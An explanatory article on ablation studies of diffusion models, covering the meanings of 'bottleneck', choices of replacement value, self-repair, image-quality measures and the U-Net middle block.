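# Bottleneck Components in Diffusion Models and What Ablating Them Shows

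## Diffusion models and four meanings of "bottleneck"

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images (and, in some recent systems, text) by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To learn what one part of the network does, researchers often disable that part and see how the output changes, which is called ablation. If the output gets much worse, they tend to call the part a "bottleneck" and usually conclude that it does some necessary work. Whether that follows depends on what "bottleneck" means, and the literature uses the word in at least four ways.

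### Denoising

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later image models vary. Take a training image $x_0$ and a step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mix the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is almost the clean image and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of $\epsilon$. Training minimizes

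$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

During training, the network receives a randomly chosen image mixed with random noise at a randomly chosen level, and it estimates the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the added noise, averaged over images, noise levels and noise samples.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, and the sampler subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this on the slightly cleaner image until it reaches step 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features of the image appear first and details last, so a component may affect layout early in sampling and texture late, and disabling it at every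 step would remove both effects. Before-and-after comparisons rely on a random seed, which fixes the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later, so the same network with the same seed and prompt produces the same image.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the diffusion process out of pixel space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a small array (the latent) and reconstruct the image from it, and then trained the denoiser on latents. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, turns a 256×256 image with three colour values per pixel into a 32×32×4 array, reducing 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Rombach and colleagues also gave the denoiser access to a prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and in cross-attention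 layers each image location receives a weighted mixture of them. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance, in which the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two noise estimates.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a variant called rectified flow, in which the noisy sample lies on a straight line between image and noise, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network estimates the direction of that line. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls these diffusion models for convenience, and the difference doesn't matter for questions about ablation.

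### The U-Net

The early diffusion models use a U-Net, a type of network. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced it for outlining cells in microscope images. Its downward path alternates convolutions with pooling. Each pooling step halves the height and width of the representation, and the next convolutions double the number of channels (a channel is one feature with a value at every location). After the lowest stage, an upward path enlarges the representation again. Pooling discards exact positions, so skip connections copy features from the downward path to the stage of the upward path with the same resolution. That stage concatenates them with the features from the stage below.

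Ho and colleagues adopted this design for denoising. Their model for 32×32 images uses four resolutions, down to 4×4, and feeds the timestep into every residual block. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 as having four encoding blocks, a "bottleneck" and four decoding blocks, with three skip connections per encoding block. Here "bottleneck" just means the block in the middle.

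Each downsampling step in the U-Net halves the height and width and doubles the channels, which halves the total count of numbers. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, trained a U-Net with added attention layers on 64×64 images of faces. By the channel counts Roy gives, the top stage holds 64×64×128 = 524,288 numbers and the 8×8 middle holds 65,536, an eighth as many. The image itself has only 12,288. These counts are a rough guide to information, but by this measure the middle is narrow compared with the stages around it and has more than five times the capacity needed for the image.

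### The diffusion transformer

Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a plain stack of transformer blocks, the diffusion transformer or DiT. It cuts the latent into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a token. With patches of 2×2, a 32×32 latent gives 256 tokens. In the largest version each token has 1,152 entries and passes through 28 blocks. Every block applies two operations in turn, self-attention (each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all tokens) and a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. Both follow the same pattern, which *FRDiff* (2023) writes out step by step and which condenses to

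$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \cdot F\big(\gamma \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta\big)$$

where $F$ is the attention or the feed-forward operation. A small side network computes the scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $\alpha$ from the timestep and the class label, so the conditioning acts on every token in the same way. The gates start at zero, and each block therefore begins training as a function that returns its input unchanged.

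The lone $x$ on the right-hand side is the residual connection, which carries the old value forward so that $F$ only adds to it. The running sum passed from block to block is the residual stream. It keeps the same width from the first block to the last, so a DiT has no narrow middle.

*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) states that diffusion transformers have replaced the U-Net as the backbone of advanced models. Some, such as U-ViT, keep the U-Net's long skip connections between shallow and deep layers. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) feed the prompt into Stable Diffusion 3 by two routes. In the first, a summary vector of the prompt and the timestep together set scales, shifts and gates. In the second, the full sequence of text tokens joins the image tokens in the attention operation,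 with separate weights for text and image. They added the second route because the summary vector keeps only coarse information about the text.

### Four claims in one word

A component is a structural bottleneck if every path from input to output passes through it. The wiring diagram shows which components qualify. In a DiT, the residual stream qualifies at every depth, but no single attention or feed-forward operation does, because a residual connection bypasses each one. The middle block of a U-Net doesn't qualify either, because the skip connections bypass it.

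A capacity bottleneck is a place where the representation can hold less information than in the stages around it. Examples are the middle of the U-Net and the latent of the autoencoder, which is also a structural bottleneck. *Let The Pixels Through* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it calls a layer that shrinks the skip features an "information bottleneck". *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024), which keeps only one skip connection per downsampling step, uses it the same way. Its larger models did as well or better with fewer skip connections, but it warns that removing them may create "bottleneck issues" in small networks.

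A causal bottleneck is a component whose ablation makes the model much worse on a stated measure. Whether a component is a causal bottleneck depends on the trained weights, so it can't be determined from an architecture diagram.

And people often mean something stronger still: that nothing else in the network can take over the component's work, or in other words that there is no redundancy. (Engineers also call a step that limits speed or memory use a bottleneck, but that is a fact about hardware and has no bearing on what a component computes.)

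Roy's paper switches between these meanings. It calls the 8×8 stage the "Middle Bottleneck", reports "critical computational bottlenecks" where ablation degraded performance by 25.6% to 128.3%, and attributes a 153.8% impact at the middle layers to "information bottleneck effects". These percentages measure harm but are not evidence that narrowness caused it, since removing a wide component with the same job could have done as much damage. *BK-SDM* (2023) deleted the entire middle stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining, and a standard image-quality score (FID, explained below; lower is better) worsened only from 13.05 to 15.60.

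A toy network helps show how much the claims can differ. Its input is four pixel brightnesses, say 2, 4, 6 and 8. Component M computes their mean, 5, and passes on only that number. A skip connection, S, bypasses M. Component D combines the outputs of M and S and should return the original pixels.

```
        ┌──► M ──┐
x ──────┤        ├──► D ──► y
        └──► S ──┘
```

Four versions of this network all reproduce the input perfectly while intact. Now set M's output to zero.

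| What S carries and D computes | Output without M | The truth about M |
|---|---|---|
| S carries the pixels; D copies them and ignores M | 2, 4, 6, 8 | M has no influence on the output |
| S carries the pixels; D takes the mean from M, or works it out from S if M gives zero | 2, 4, 6, 8 | M is in use, and D has a substitute |
| S carries the pixels; D subtracts their mean and adds M's value | −3, −1, 1, 3 | M is in use; S holds the same information, but D's weights discard it |
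| S carries only each pixel's distance from the mean; D adds M's value | −3, −1, 1, 3 | M is in use, and nothing else reaching D holds the mean |

M is a capacity bottleneck in all four versions (one number against four), a causal bottleneck in two, and a structural bottleneck in none. Ablating M gives the same result whether M has no influence or D has a ready substitute for it. The third and fourth versions also give the same result as each other, even though M's information survives on the skip connection in the third, where a small change to D's weights would repair the damage, and is gone in the fourth, where no change to D alone could. The result also depends on replacing M's output with zero, since a typical brightness value would have done less harm. Real networks can contain something like D's substitute, in the form of later components that partly compensate for the ablation within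 the same pass, which researchers call self-repair.

### Measures of harm

In the toy example, the output −3, −1, 1, 3 would get a perfect score on a measure that considers only the contrasts between pixels. A "large loss" is always a loss on some particular measure, and the common measures for image generators fairly often give conflicting results.

One-step denoising error is the training loss on images outside the training set. To measure it, one adds noise to a real image, runs the network once, and compares its estimate with the noise. This takes little compute and isolates a single pass, but it does not test generation, where the network works on its own earlier output and errors can build up or cancel. The weighting of noise levels also matters. When Ho and colleagues trained on the full likelihood bound, which weights the noise levels differently from the simple loss above, the model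 reached a slightly better likelihood bound on the CIFAR10 photographs (3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension) but produced far worse images (FID 13.51 against 3.17). Esser and colleagues warn that losses of different training formulations do not necessarily track sample quality, although lower validation loss did go with better images when they scaled up one design. Their evidence comes from intact models, and the same relation may not hold for an ablated network.

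FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two collections of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. An image classifier, Inception, turns each image into a feature vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the reference images ($r$) with those of the generated images ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r}$$

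An FID of zero means that the means and covariances agree, which is much weaker than agreement between the images. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, optimized 512 images of visual noise to match the mean and covariance of real photographs. The noise images scored 24.7, while real photographs held out from the reference set scored 58.6. The real photographs scored that high because the sample was small. Chen also compared two sets of real CIFAR images and obtained 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000, so FID values from ablation studies with different sample sizes are not comparable. *TRIG* (2026) reports that resizing and compression also shift the score, and that the estimator has a bias that varies with the model.

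A rise in FID need not mean worse images, either. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) show that for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with captioned COCO photographs as the reference, stronger guidance or more sampling steps improve the average score of individual images but worsen FID. They traced two thirds of the increase from extra steps to one direction in feature space, along which the generated images drift towards simple scenes with a single subject. *CADMA* (2026) notes that a difference in FID also doesn't show whether fidelity, diversity or both changed. FID poses a further problem for ablation because it ignores which image came from which seed, so a network can produce an entirely different image for every prompt and keep the same FID.

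LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images. A pretrained vision network processes both, and LPIPS sums the differences between their internal features, using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. In an ablation study, the two images come from the intact and the ablated network, run from the same seed. LPIPS measures how much the image changed, which is not necessarily how much worse it got. Ho and colleagues generated several faces from the same starting noise, varying only the noise added along the way, and the faces differed significantly. Runs that separated later shared features such as pose and hair colour. LPIPS between two faces that separated early could well be high, even though the same intact network generated both. An ablation that disturbs the early steps can likewise raise LPIPS without making the image worse.

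The CLIP score is the usual measure of how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) defines the score as the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's. A recognizable but ugly image can score well. Two of the formulations that Esser and colleagues trained on ImageNet had CLIP scores of 0.253 and 0.254 but FIDs of 44 and 114 (computed on CLIP features instead of Inception's).

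Learned preference scores, such as HPS-v2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) and ImageReward, estimate how much people would like an image generated for a given prompt. Researchers trained both models on people's judgments of generated images. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* cites experiments in which ImageReward agreed with human rankings better than FID or the CLIP score did. But these models score each image alone, so a network's average score doesn't fall if it produces nearly the same attractive picture from every seed. They also don't compare the image with what the intact network would have generated, so the score might not change if an ablation replaced a memorized face with a pleasant stranger's.

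## What removing a component can show

Researchers rarely write out the whole argument that leads from an ablation to a claim about what a component does. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Replacing the component's output made the network's output worse.
2. The replacement took away the component's information and did nothing else.
3. No other component made up for the loss.
4. Therefore the network needs the component.
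5. Therefore the component's role is to supply whatever went missing.

Removing a component shows only that the output got worse on the measure and inputs the researcher chose. A component that contributes nothing can look essential if the replacement did more than remove information, and an important one can look unimportant if other components made up for the loss. Even when the network does need the component, its role may be quite different from what disappeared from the output.

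### The value that takes the component's place

Later layers need an input, so a researcher who removes a component's output has to replace it with something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements on language models with a new one, optimal ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

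Zero may look like the obvious way to represent "nothing", but a small example shows how it can go wrong. Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x + c) - 5$$

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and component $c$ outputs 5 whatever the input is. For $x=-1$ and $x=1$ the outputs are −1 and 1, so the network copies its input. Set $c$ to zero and the outputs become −5 and −4. Set $c$ to its mean, which is 5, and nothing changes. Copying $c$ from a run on another input also gives 5.

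Component $c$ carries no information about $x$, so the zero ablation had none to remove. The rest of the network depends on $c$ as an offset that keeps $x+c$ in the range where relu passes it through, and the final −5 then cancels that offset. The network does need a 5 at that point, but an engineer could replace $c$ with a fixed 5 in the formula and lose nothing, so $c$ isn't what people usually mean by a bottleneck. The choice between zero and the mean also matters in real networks, as with the massive activations in diffusion transformers discussed below.

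Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. It can delete information about the current input that later components use, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components, so that later activations take values that never occurred in training.

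They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and takes the correct label entirely from one component. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5. Measured by KL divergence (how far the new probabilities are from the intact network's), the loss would be log 2, about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has on the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation makes this swap whenever the random draw picks the other input. A randomly drawn value contains as much information about the current input as a constant does, so the extra loss can't come from deleting information.

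The purpose of optimal ablation is to keep this extra loss small. Write $M(x)$ for the network's normal output and $M_A(x,a)$ for its output when component $A$ has the value $a$. The replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between two outputs. It is the constant for which the ablated network stays closest, on average, to the intact one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In principle no other replacement that is independent of the input can do better. A random replacement gives an average of the losses from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. So when zero ablation costs more than optimal ablation, they attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

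They measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately.

| Replacement | Mean loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|
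| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about two thirds of the harm from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation, without giving the network any information about the input. The choice of constant also changes how components rank in importance, which is mostly what researchers want to know. Li and Janson also ran a counterfactual ablation, which copies the component's value from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little except the information under study. Its ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation and only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

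Optimal ablation can mislead when a component always carries strong and exact information about the input, because there may be no neutral constant to replace it with. The fitting can also make a component seem less important than it is, because, as Li and Janson acknowledge, it may bring out mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task. A small loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the network can manage without the component's information, which is a little weaker than showing that it normally does.

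Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far a replacement overshoots. They asked language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a twin that differs in one fact. A neuron's values on the two statements define a scale. Its own value is +1, the twin's value is −1, and the midpoint $m$, which favours neither answer, is 0. A replacement value $v$ then has the position, or dose,

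$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the twin's value minus the neuron's own value. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m=2$. On the true statement, zero ablation has a dose of 4/(−2) = −2, well past the value that signals "false". On the false statement the dose is 4/2 = +2, which is the correct signal at double strength. Setting this neuron to zero pushes the model towards "false" both times, damaging one answer and reinforcing the other, and at no point does it just take the signal away. The mean comes out near the midpoint on average. But the formula divides by $\Delta$, so for pairs on which the neuron's two values are close together, even the mean can be a large dose.

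### Components that make up for the loss

Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses. Let $y = \max(u, v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are both copies of an input that is either 2 or 4. Setting either one to zero leaves the output correct, because the other still holds the right number. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input.

Here is the mean squared error that each replacement causes in the two examples:

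| Replacement | $c$ replaced | $u$ replaced | $u$ and $v$ replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second example, setting $u$ to zero does no harm, but fixing it at its mean of 3 does, because an input of 2 then comes out as 3. The best constant for $u$ alone is any value up to 2. Neither zero nor the mean is safe in general, because the effect depends on what later components do with the value. Li and Janson take a negligible loss under optimal ablation to confirm that a component provides no relevant information for the task. In this example, that is true of $u$ only in the sense that it provides nothing that $v$ doesn't also provide. Finding such redundant pairs requires ablating components together, and the 156 components of GPT-2 small already form 12,090 pairs.

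In this example, $v$ keeps doing exactly what it did before. In self-repair, a later component changes its output after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) measured this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and the outputs of all its layers add up to produce these scores, called logits. One can therefore measure a layer's importance by how much its own output adds to the leading candidate's logit (its direct effect), or by how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond (its total effect).

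When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer with its output on other prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though the ablation also takes away input that later layers might use. A later attention layer added more to the leading candidate's logit than it had in the intact model, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network, which is a measure of how regular the response was, not of how much of the loss was restored. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random components during training, so the compensation can't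 be due to the model learning to cope with missing parts that way, as an earlier explanation had proposed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair under more ordinary conditions, ablating single attention heads instead of whole layers and using general text. They tested several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Self-repair appeared in many of the later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. The loss of the same head might be almost fully compensated for on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

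Part of the explanation turned out to be arithmetic. Before the model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step scales up everything that remains. With $S'$ for the factor after the ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda derive

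$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component changed its output. On average, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure that Rushing and Nanda call a rough indication. In the head they used as an example, zero ablation shrank the stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while resampling shrank it on about 91% of them. Diffusion transformer blocks apply the same kind of normalization, so something similar could happen there.

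They traced another part to neurons that counteract the head in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 7, for a net contribution of 3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 3 instead of the 10 predicted from the direct effect. It looks as if something replaced the missing 7, but the neuron was already cancelling that amount before the ablation.

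Ahmad and colleagues argue that this accounts for self-repair generally. They changed the dose in one or two neurons that carry about half of the true-or-false signal, and measured how the contribution $E$ of later components changed. If a backup switched on when the signal failed, $E$ would stay flat and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

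Of 81 later components (single neurons or single directions in the weights), 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On this account, the opposition exists before the ablation, and the ablation reduces it.

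That is good evidence against a switch in the components they tested, across four model families. But they chose those components because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they studied only one task, which had a one-word answer. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies used different tasks and measures. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, and results from one task are limited evidence against that view.

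If removing a component makes the output worse even though the rest of the network compensates, the component is more important than the damage suggests. If the output stays the same, the component may have been idle, opposed by another or backed up by another, and the ablation alone isn't enough to determine which. Compensation also distorts rankings of components by the harm from removing them, because that harm depends on both what each component contributes and how much of that contribution the rest of the network restores.

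### Removal over many denoising steps

All of these experiments measure what happens in a single pass. A diffusion model runs the same component at every denoising step, and each step works on the result of the one before. McGrath and colleagues note that their causal analysis extends to diffusion models if the sources of noise are added as extra inputs. In the resulting causal graph, a sampler with 50 steps contains 50 copies of the component, and a researcher can ablate one copy, a range of them or all of them.

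These are different experiments, as a simplified model shows. Let $e_k$ be the deviation from the intact run, with the same seed, after $k$ steps. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $r$, and an ablated step adds a new deviation $d$ of 1:

$$e_{k+1} = r\,e_k + d_k$$

After ten steps the final deviation is:

| Factor $r$ | Ablated at the first step only | Ablated at the last step only | Ablated at all ten steps |
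|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (later steps correct) | 0.002 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 (later steps preserve) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 (later steps amplify) | 5.2 | 1 | 26.0 |

If later steps correct errors, ablating the component only at the first step has almost no effect, and ablating it only at the last step has half the effect of removing it throughout. If later steps amplify errors, the first step looks five times as important as the last, although the ablation changed both in the same way. A real denoiser has no single factor $r$. It may correct a wrong texture but build on a wrong layout, since Ho and colleagues found that the large features of an image appear first. A deviation also need not be a fault, because an early ablation might move a face to the left and the later steps would then finish a good face there.

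In this model, the effect of removing the component at every step is the sum of the ten single-step effects. This need not hold in real networks. Later steps may need the same component to correct an error, in which case removing it throughout also prevents the correction and does more damage than the sum. Steps can also be redundant, like the components in the $\max(u,v)$ example. If a component has ten chances to write some feature of the prompt into the image and one is enough, removing it at any single step does nothing, but removing it at every step loses the feature.

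Guidance also affects what an ablation shows, because the sampler combines its estimates with and without the prompt as $\epsilon_{\text{without}} + w(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$, where $w$ is the guidance weight. If an ablation shifts both estimates by the same amount, the combined estimate shifts by that amount. If it shifts only the estimate made with the prompt, the combined estimate shifts $w$ times as far, or 7.5 times as far when $w = 7.5$. A component can therefore seem to matter mostly for the prompt because the sampler magnifies errors that affect only the estimate made with the prompt.

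Choosing the replacement value also takes more care. A component's typical output can change with the noise level, so an average over all steps may not match its typical output at any step. A separate average for each step avoids this problem but preserves the component's information about the timestep, which is part of the input. The right choice depends on whether the researcher wants to remove that information too. A constant fitted to keep the one-step error low isn't guaranteed to be the best one for the finished image.

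### From necessity to role

If a researcher uses a fair replacement for the component, checks for compensation and still finds that the output gets worse, then this trained network needs the component for this outcome on these inputs. Only retraining can show whether a network trained without the component would need it.

A component can be necessary without being sufficient, and testing sufficiency takes another experiment. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran both kinds of experiment in *GAN Dissection*, on generative adversarial networks, which produce an image from random numbers in a single pass. They used a segmentation model, which labels the objects in a picture, to find units (single channels) that were active where a given kind of object appeared. Setting the tree units to zero removed trees from the scene. They then switched units on in places where the network would have left them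 off. Switching on door units could add a door to a building, but generally not to the sky. The door units were therefore sufficient only where the rest of the network supplied suitable surroundings, which removing units could not have shown.

Another way to test sufficiency is to keep a small part of a network and ablate everything else. The choice of replacement value matters just as much in this test. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for the set of 1,000 connections, out of 32,491, that best completed the sentences about Mary and John. When they replaced the other connections with optimal constants, the loss was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. A part may therefore look insufficient only because the replacement values give it misleading input.

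The last step of the argument, inferring what a component does from what is lost without it, can fail even in a system whose every part is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502 chip. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, counting a game as lost if its first frame never appeared. Disabling a transistor stopped none of the games in 1,565 cases, all three in 1,560, two in 200 and only one in 186.

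By the usual argument, those 186 are Donkey Kong transistors, Space Invaders transistors and Pitfall transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits with simple general functions, such as adding two binary numbers, and nothing in the chip is specific to a game. Probably one game happened to depend on a certain operation before its first frame and the others didn't. Adding a fourth game would probably change the groups, even though the chip stayed the same. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. In a diffusion model, prompts take the place of games, so an ablation that spoils only pictures of hands doesn't show that the component represents hands.

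The chip study also depended on a replacement value. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. This would have no effect if the transistor was already on whenever it mattered, just as replacing $c$ with 5 has no effect. Forcing the transistors off might have produced a different list.

We can check the answer for the chip because engineers designed it and the design is on record. A trained network also has designers, but they choose only its layout, and training determines what the parts do. Suppose the designer of the first toy network had added $c$ for the purpose of bringing in information from a prompt. Training then left it stuck at 5, so its learned role is to supply a fixed offset. Setting it to zero makes the output −5 or −4. The designed purpose, the learned role and the effect of ablation can't be inferred from one another.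 Someone who knew only the design would look for prompt information that isn't there, and someone who knew only the ablation result might conclude that $c$ is mainly responsible for copying the input.

A claim about a component's role needs a test that could prove it wrong. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard in which one describes a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so precisely that an artificial replacement could do its job. This is easy for $c$, since a constant 5 does everything $c$ does. Li and Janson suggest a less demanding version for real components. To test the claim that only certain directions in a component's output matter, one can keep those directions, replace the rest with the best constant, and see whether the network still works. To test the claim that the component only sorts inputs into a few classes, one can restrict its output to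 one fixed value per class and run the same check. Other components may have compensated even if the network still works, so the test is strongest when the same description also predicts the effect of changing the component's output instead of removing it.

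## The middle block of the U-Net

Papers on diffusion models routinely call the lowest block of the U-Net "the bottleneck". In Stable Diffusion the block is fairly narrow, as its name suggests, but a great deal of information goes around it, and the model still makes recognizable pictures without it. In a smaller model of faces, however, removing the middle block did more harm than removing any other part. These results seem contradictory, but they differ because the two experiments put different things in the block's place.

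### Its size and the paths around it

The middle block of Stable Diffusion's U-Net is a capacity bottleneck compared with the outer stages. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) lists the first stage's output as 320 channels at 64×64 locations, or 1,310,720 numbers, and the middle block's as 1,280 channels at 8×8 locations, or 81,920 numbers, a sixteenth as many. But the middle block's output is five times as large as the latent that enters the U-Net, which holds 64×64×4 = 16,384 numbers for a 512×512 image, and the noise estimate that leaves it is the same size as the latent. The middle block is also no narrower than the last downward stage and the first upward stage, which also work at 8×8 with 1,280 channels.

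Skip connections bypass the middle block, so it isn't a structural bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the features from the first stage go down through 32×32 and 16×16 to 8×8, pass through the middle block and come back up. Features from three points in the first stage, each with 1,310,720 numbers, also go straight across to the last upward stage, where they join the features coming up from lower resolutions. The same happens at 32×32 and 16×16. Even at 8×8, the features that enter the middle block also reach the first upward stage by a skip connection.

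The middle block could still do something that the paths around it can't. For a 512×512 image, each of its 64 locations covers 64×64 pixels, so a 3×3 convolution there combines information across more than a third of the picture's width. That would suit it to large shapes and layout. *Dynamic Importance in Diffusion U-Net for Enhanced Image Synthesis* (2025) cites a related finding from FreeU, a study of the U-Net's two routes, that the main path mostly does the denoising while the skip connections bring fine detail into the decoder (the upward path). But this doesn't single out the middle block, because the main path includes every block on the way down and up. Distant parts of the image can also exchange information outside the middle, since attention connects any two locations directly and 15 of Stable Diffusion's 16 attention blocks are in the outer stages.

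### Removing the middle of a face model

The experiment that speaks most strongly for a bottleneck is Roy's. The face model has 262 million parameters, and its middle consists of a residual block, an attention layer and another residual block. Roy removed the outputs of one group of layers at a time and measured the one-step denoising error at $t = 300$ on synthetic faces. The impact score is the relative increase in that error:

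$$I = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{removed}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{intact}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

The intact network had an error of 0.0246. In the order in which the signal passes through the layers, the results were:

| Layers removed | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Early encoder | 0.0304 | 23.5% |
| Middle encoder | 0.0458 | 86.3% |
| Late encoder | 0.0371 | 50.7% |
| Middle block | 0.0624 | 153.8% |
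| Early decoder | 0.0338 | 37.3% |
| Middle decoder | 0.0379 | 53.9% |
| Late decoder | 0.0546 | 121.9% |

Roy attributes the largest figure to the block's position as "a structural chokepoint through which all information must pass". But the decoder receives skip connections at all four resolutions, so some information can bypass the block. The measured error suggests that most of it does. If the network estimates noise with a variance of 1, as is usual, a network that always output zero would have an error of about 1. Without its middle block, Roy's network has an error of 0.0624, so it still accounts for about 94% of the noise, and most of the information it needs to do this must reach the output another way. The 153.8% increase is large mainly because the intact network's error is so small.

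The table gives little support to the weaker claim that the harm comes from the middle's limited capacity. Removing the late decoder layers did the second most harm, though they produce the full-resolution output, where the representation is widest. Removing the late encoder or the early decoder, which are right next to the middle, did far less. Roy suggests that errors in the late decoder go straight to the output, with no later layers to correct them. This explanation is plausible and doesn't depend on capacity.

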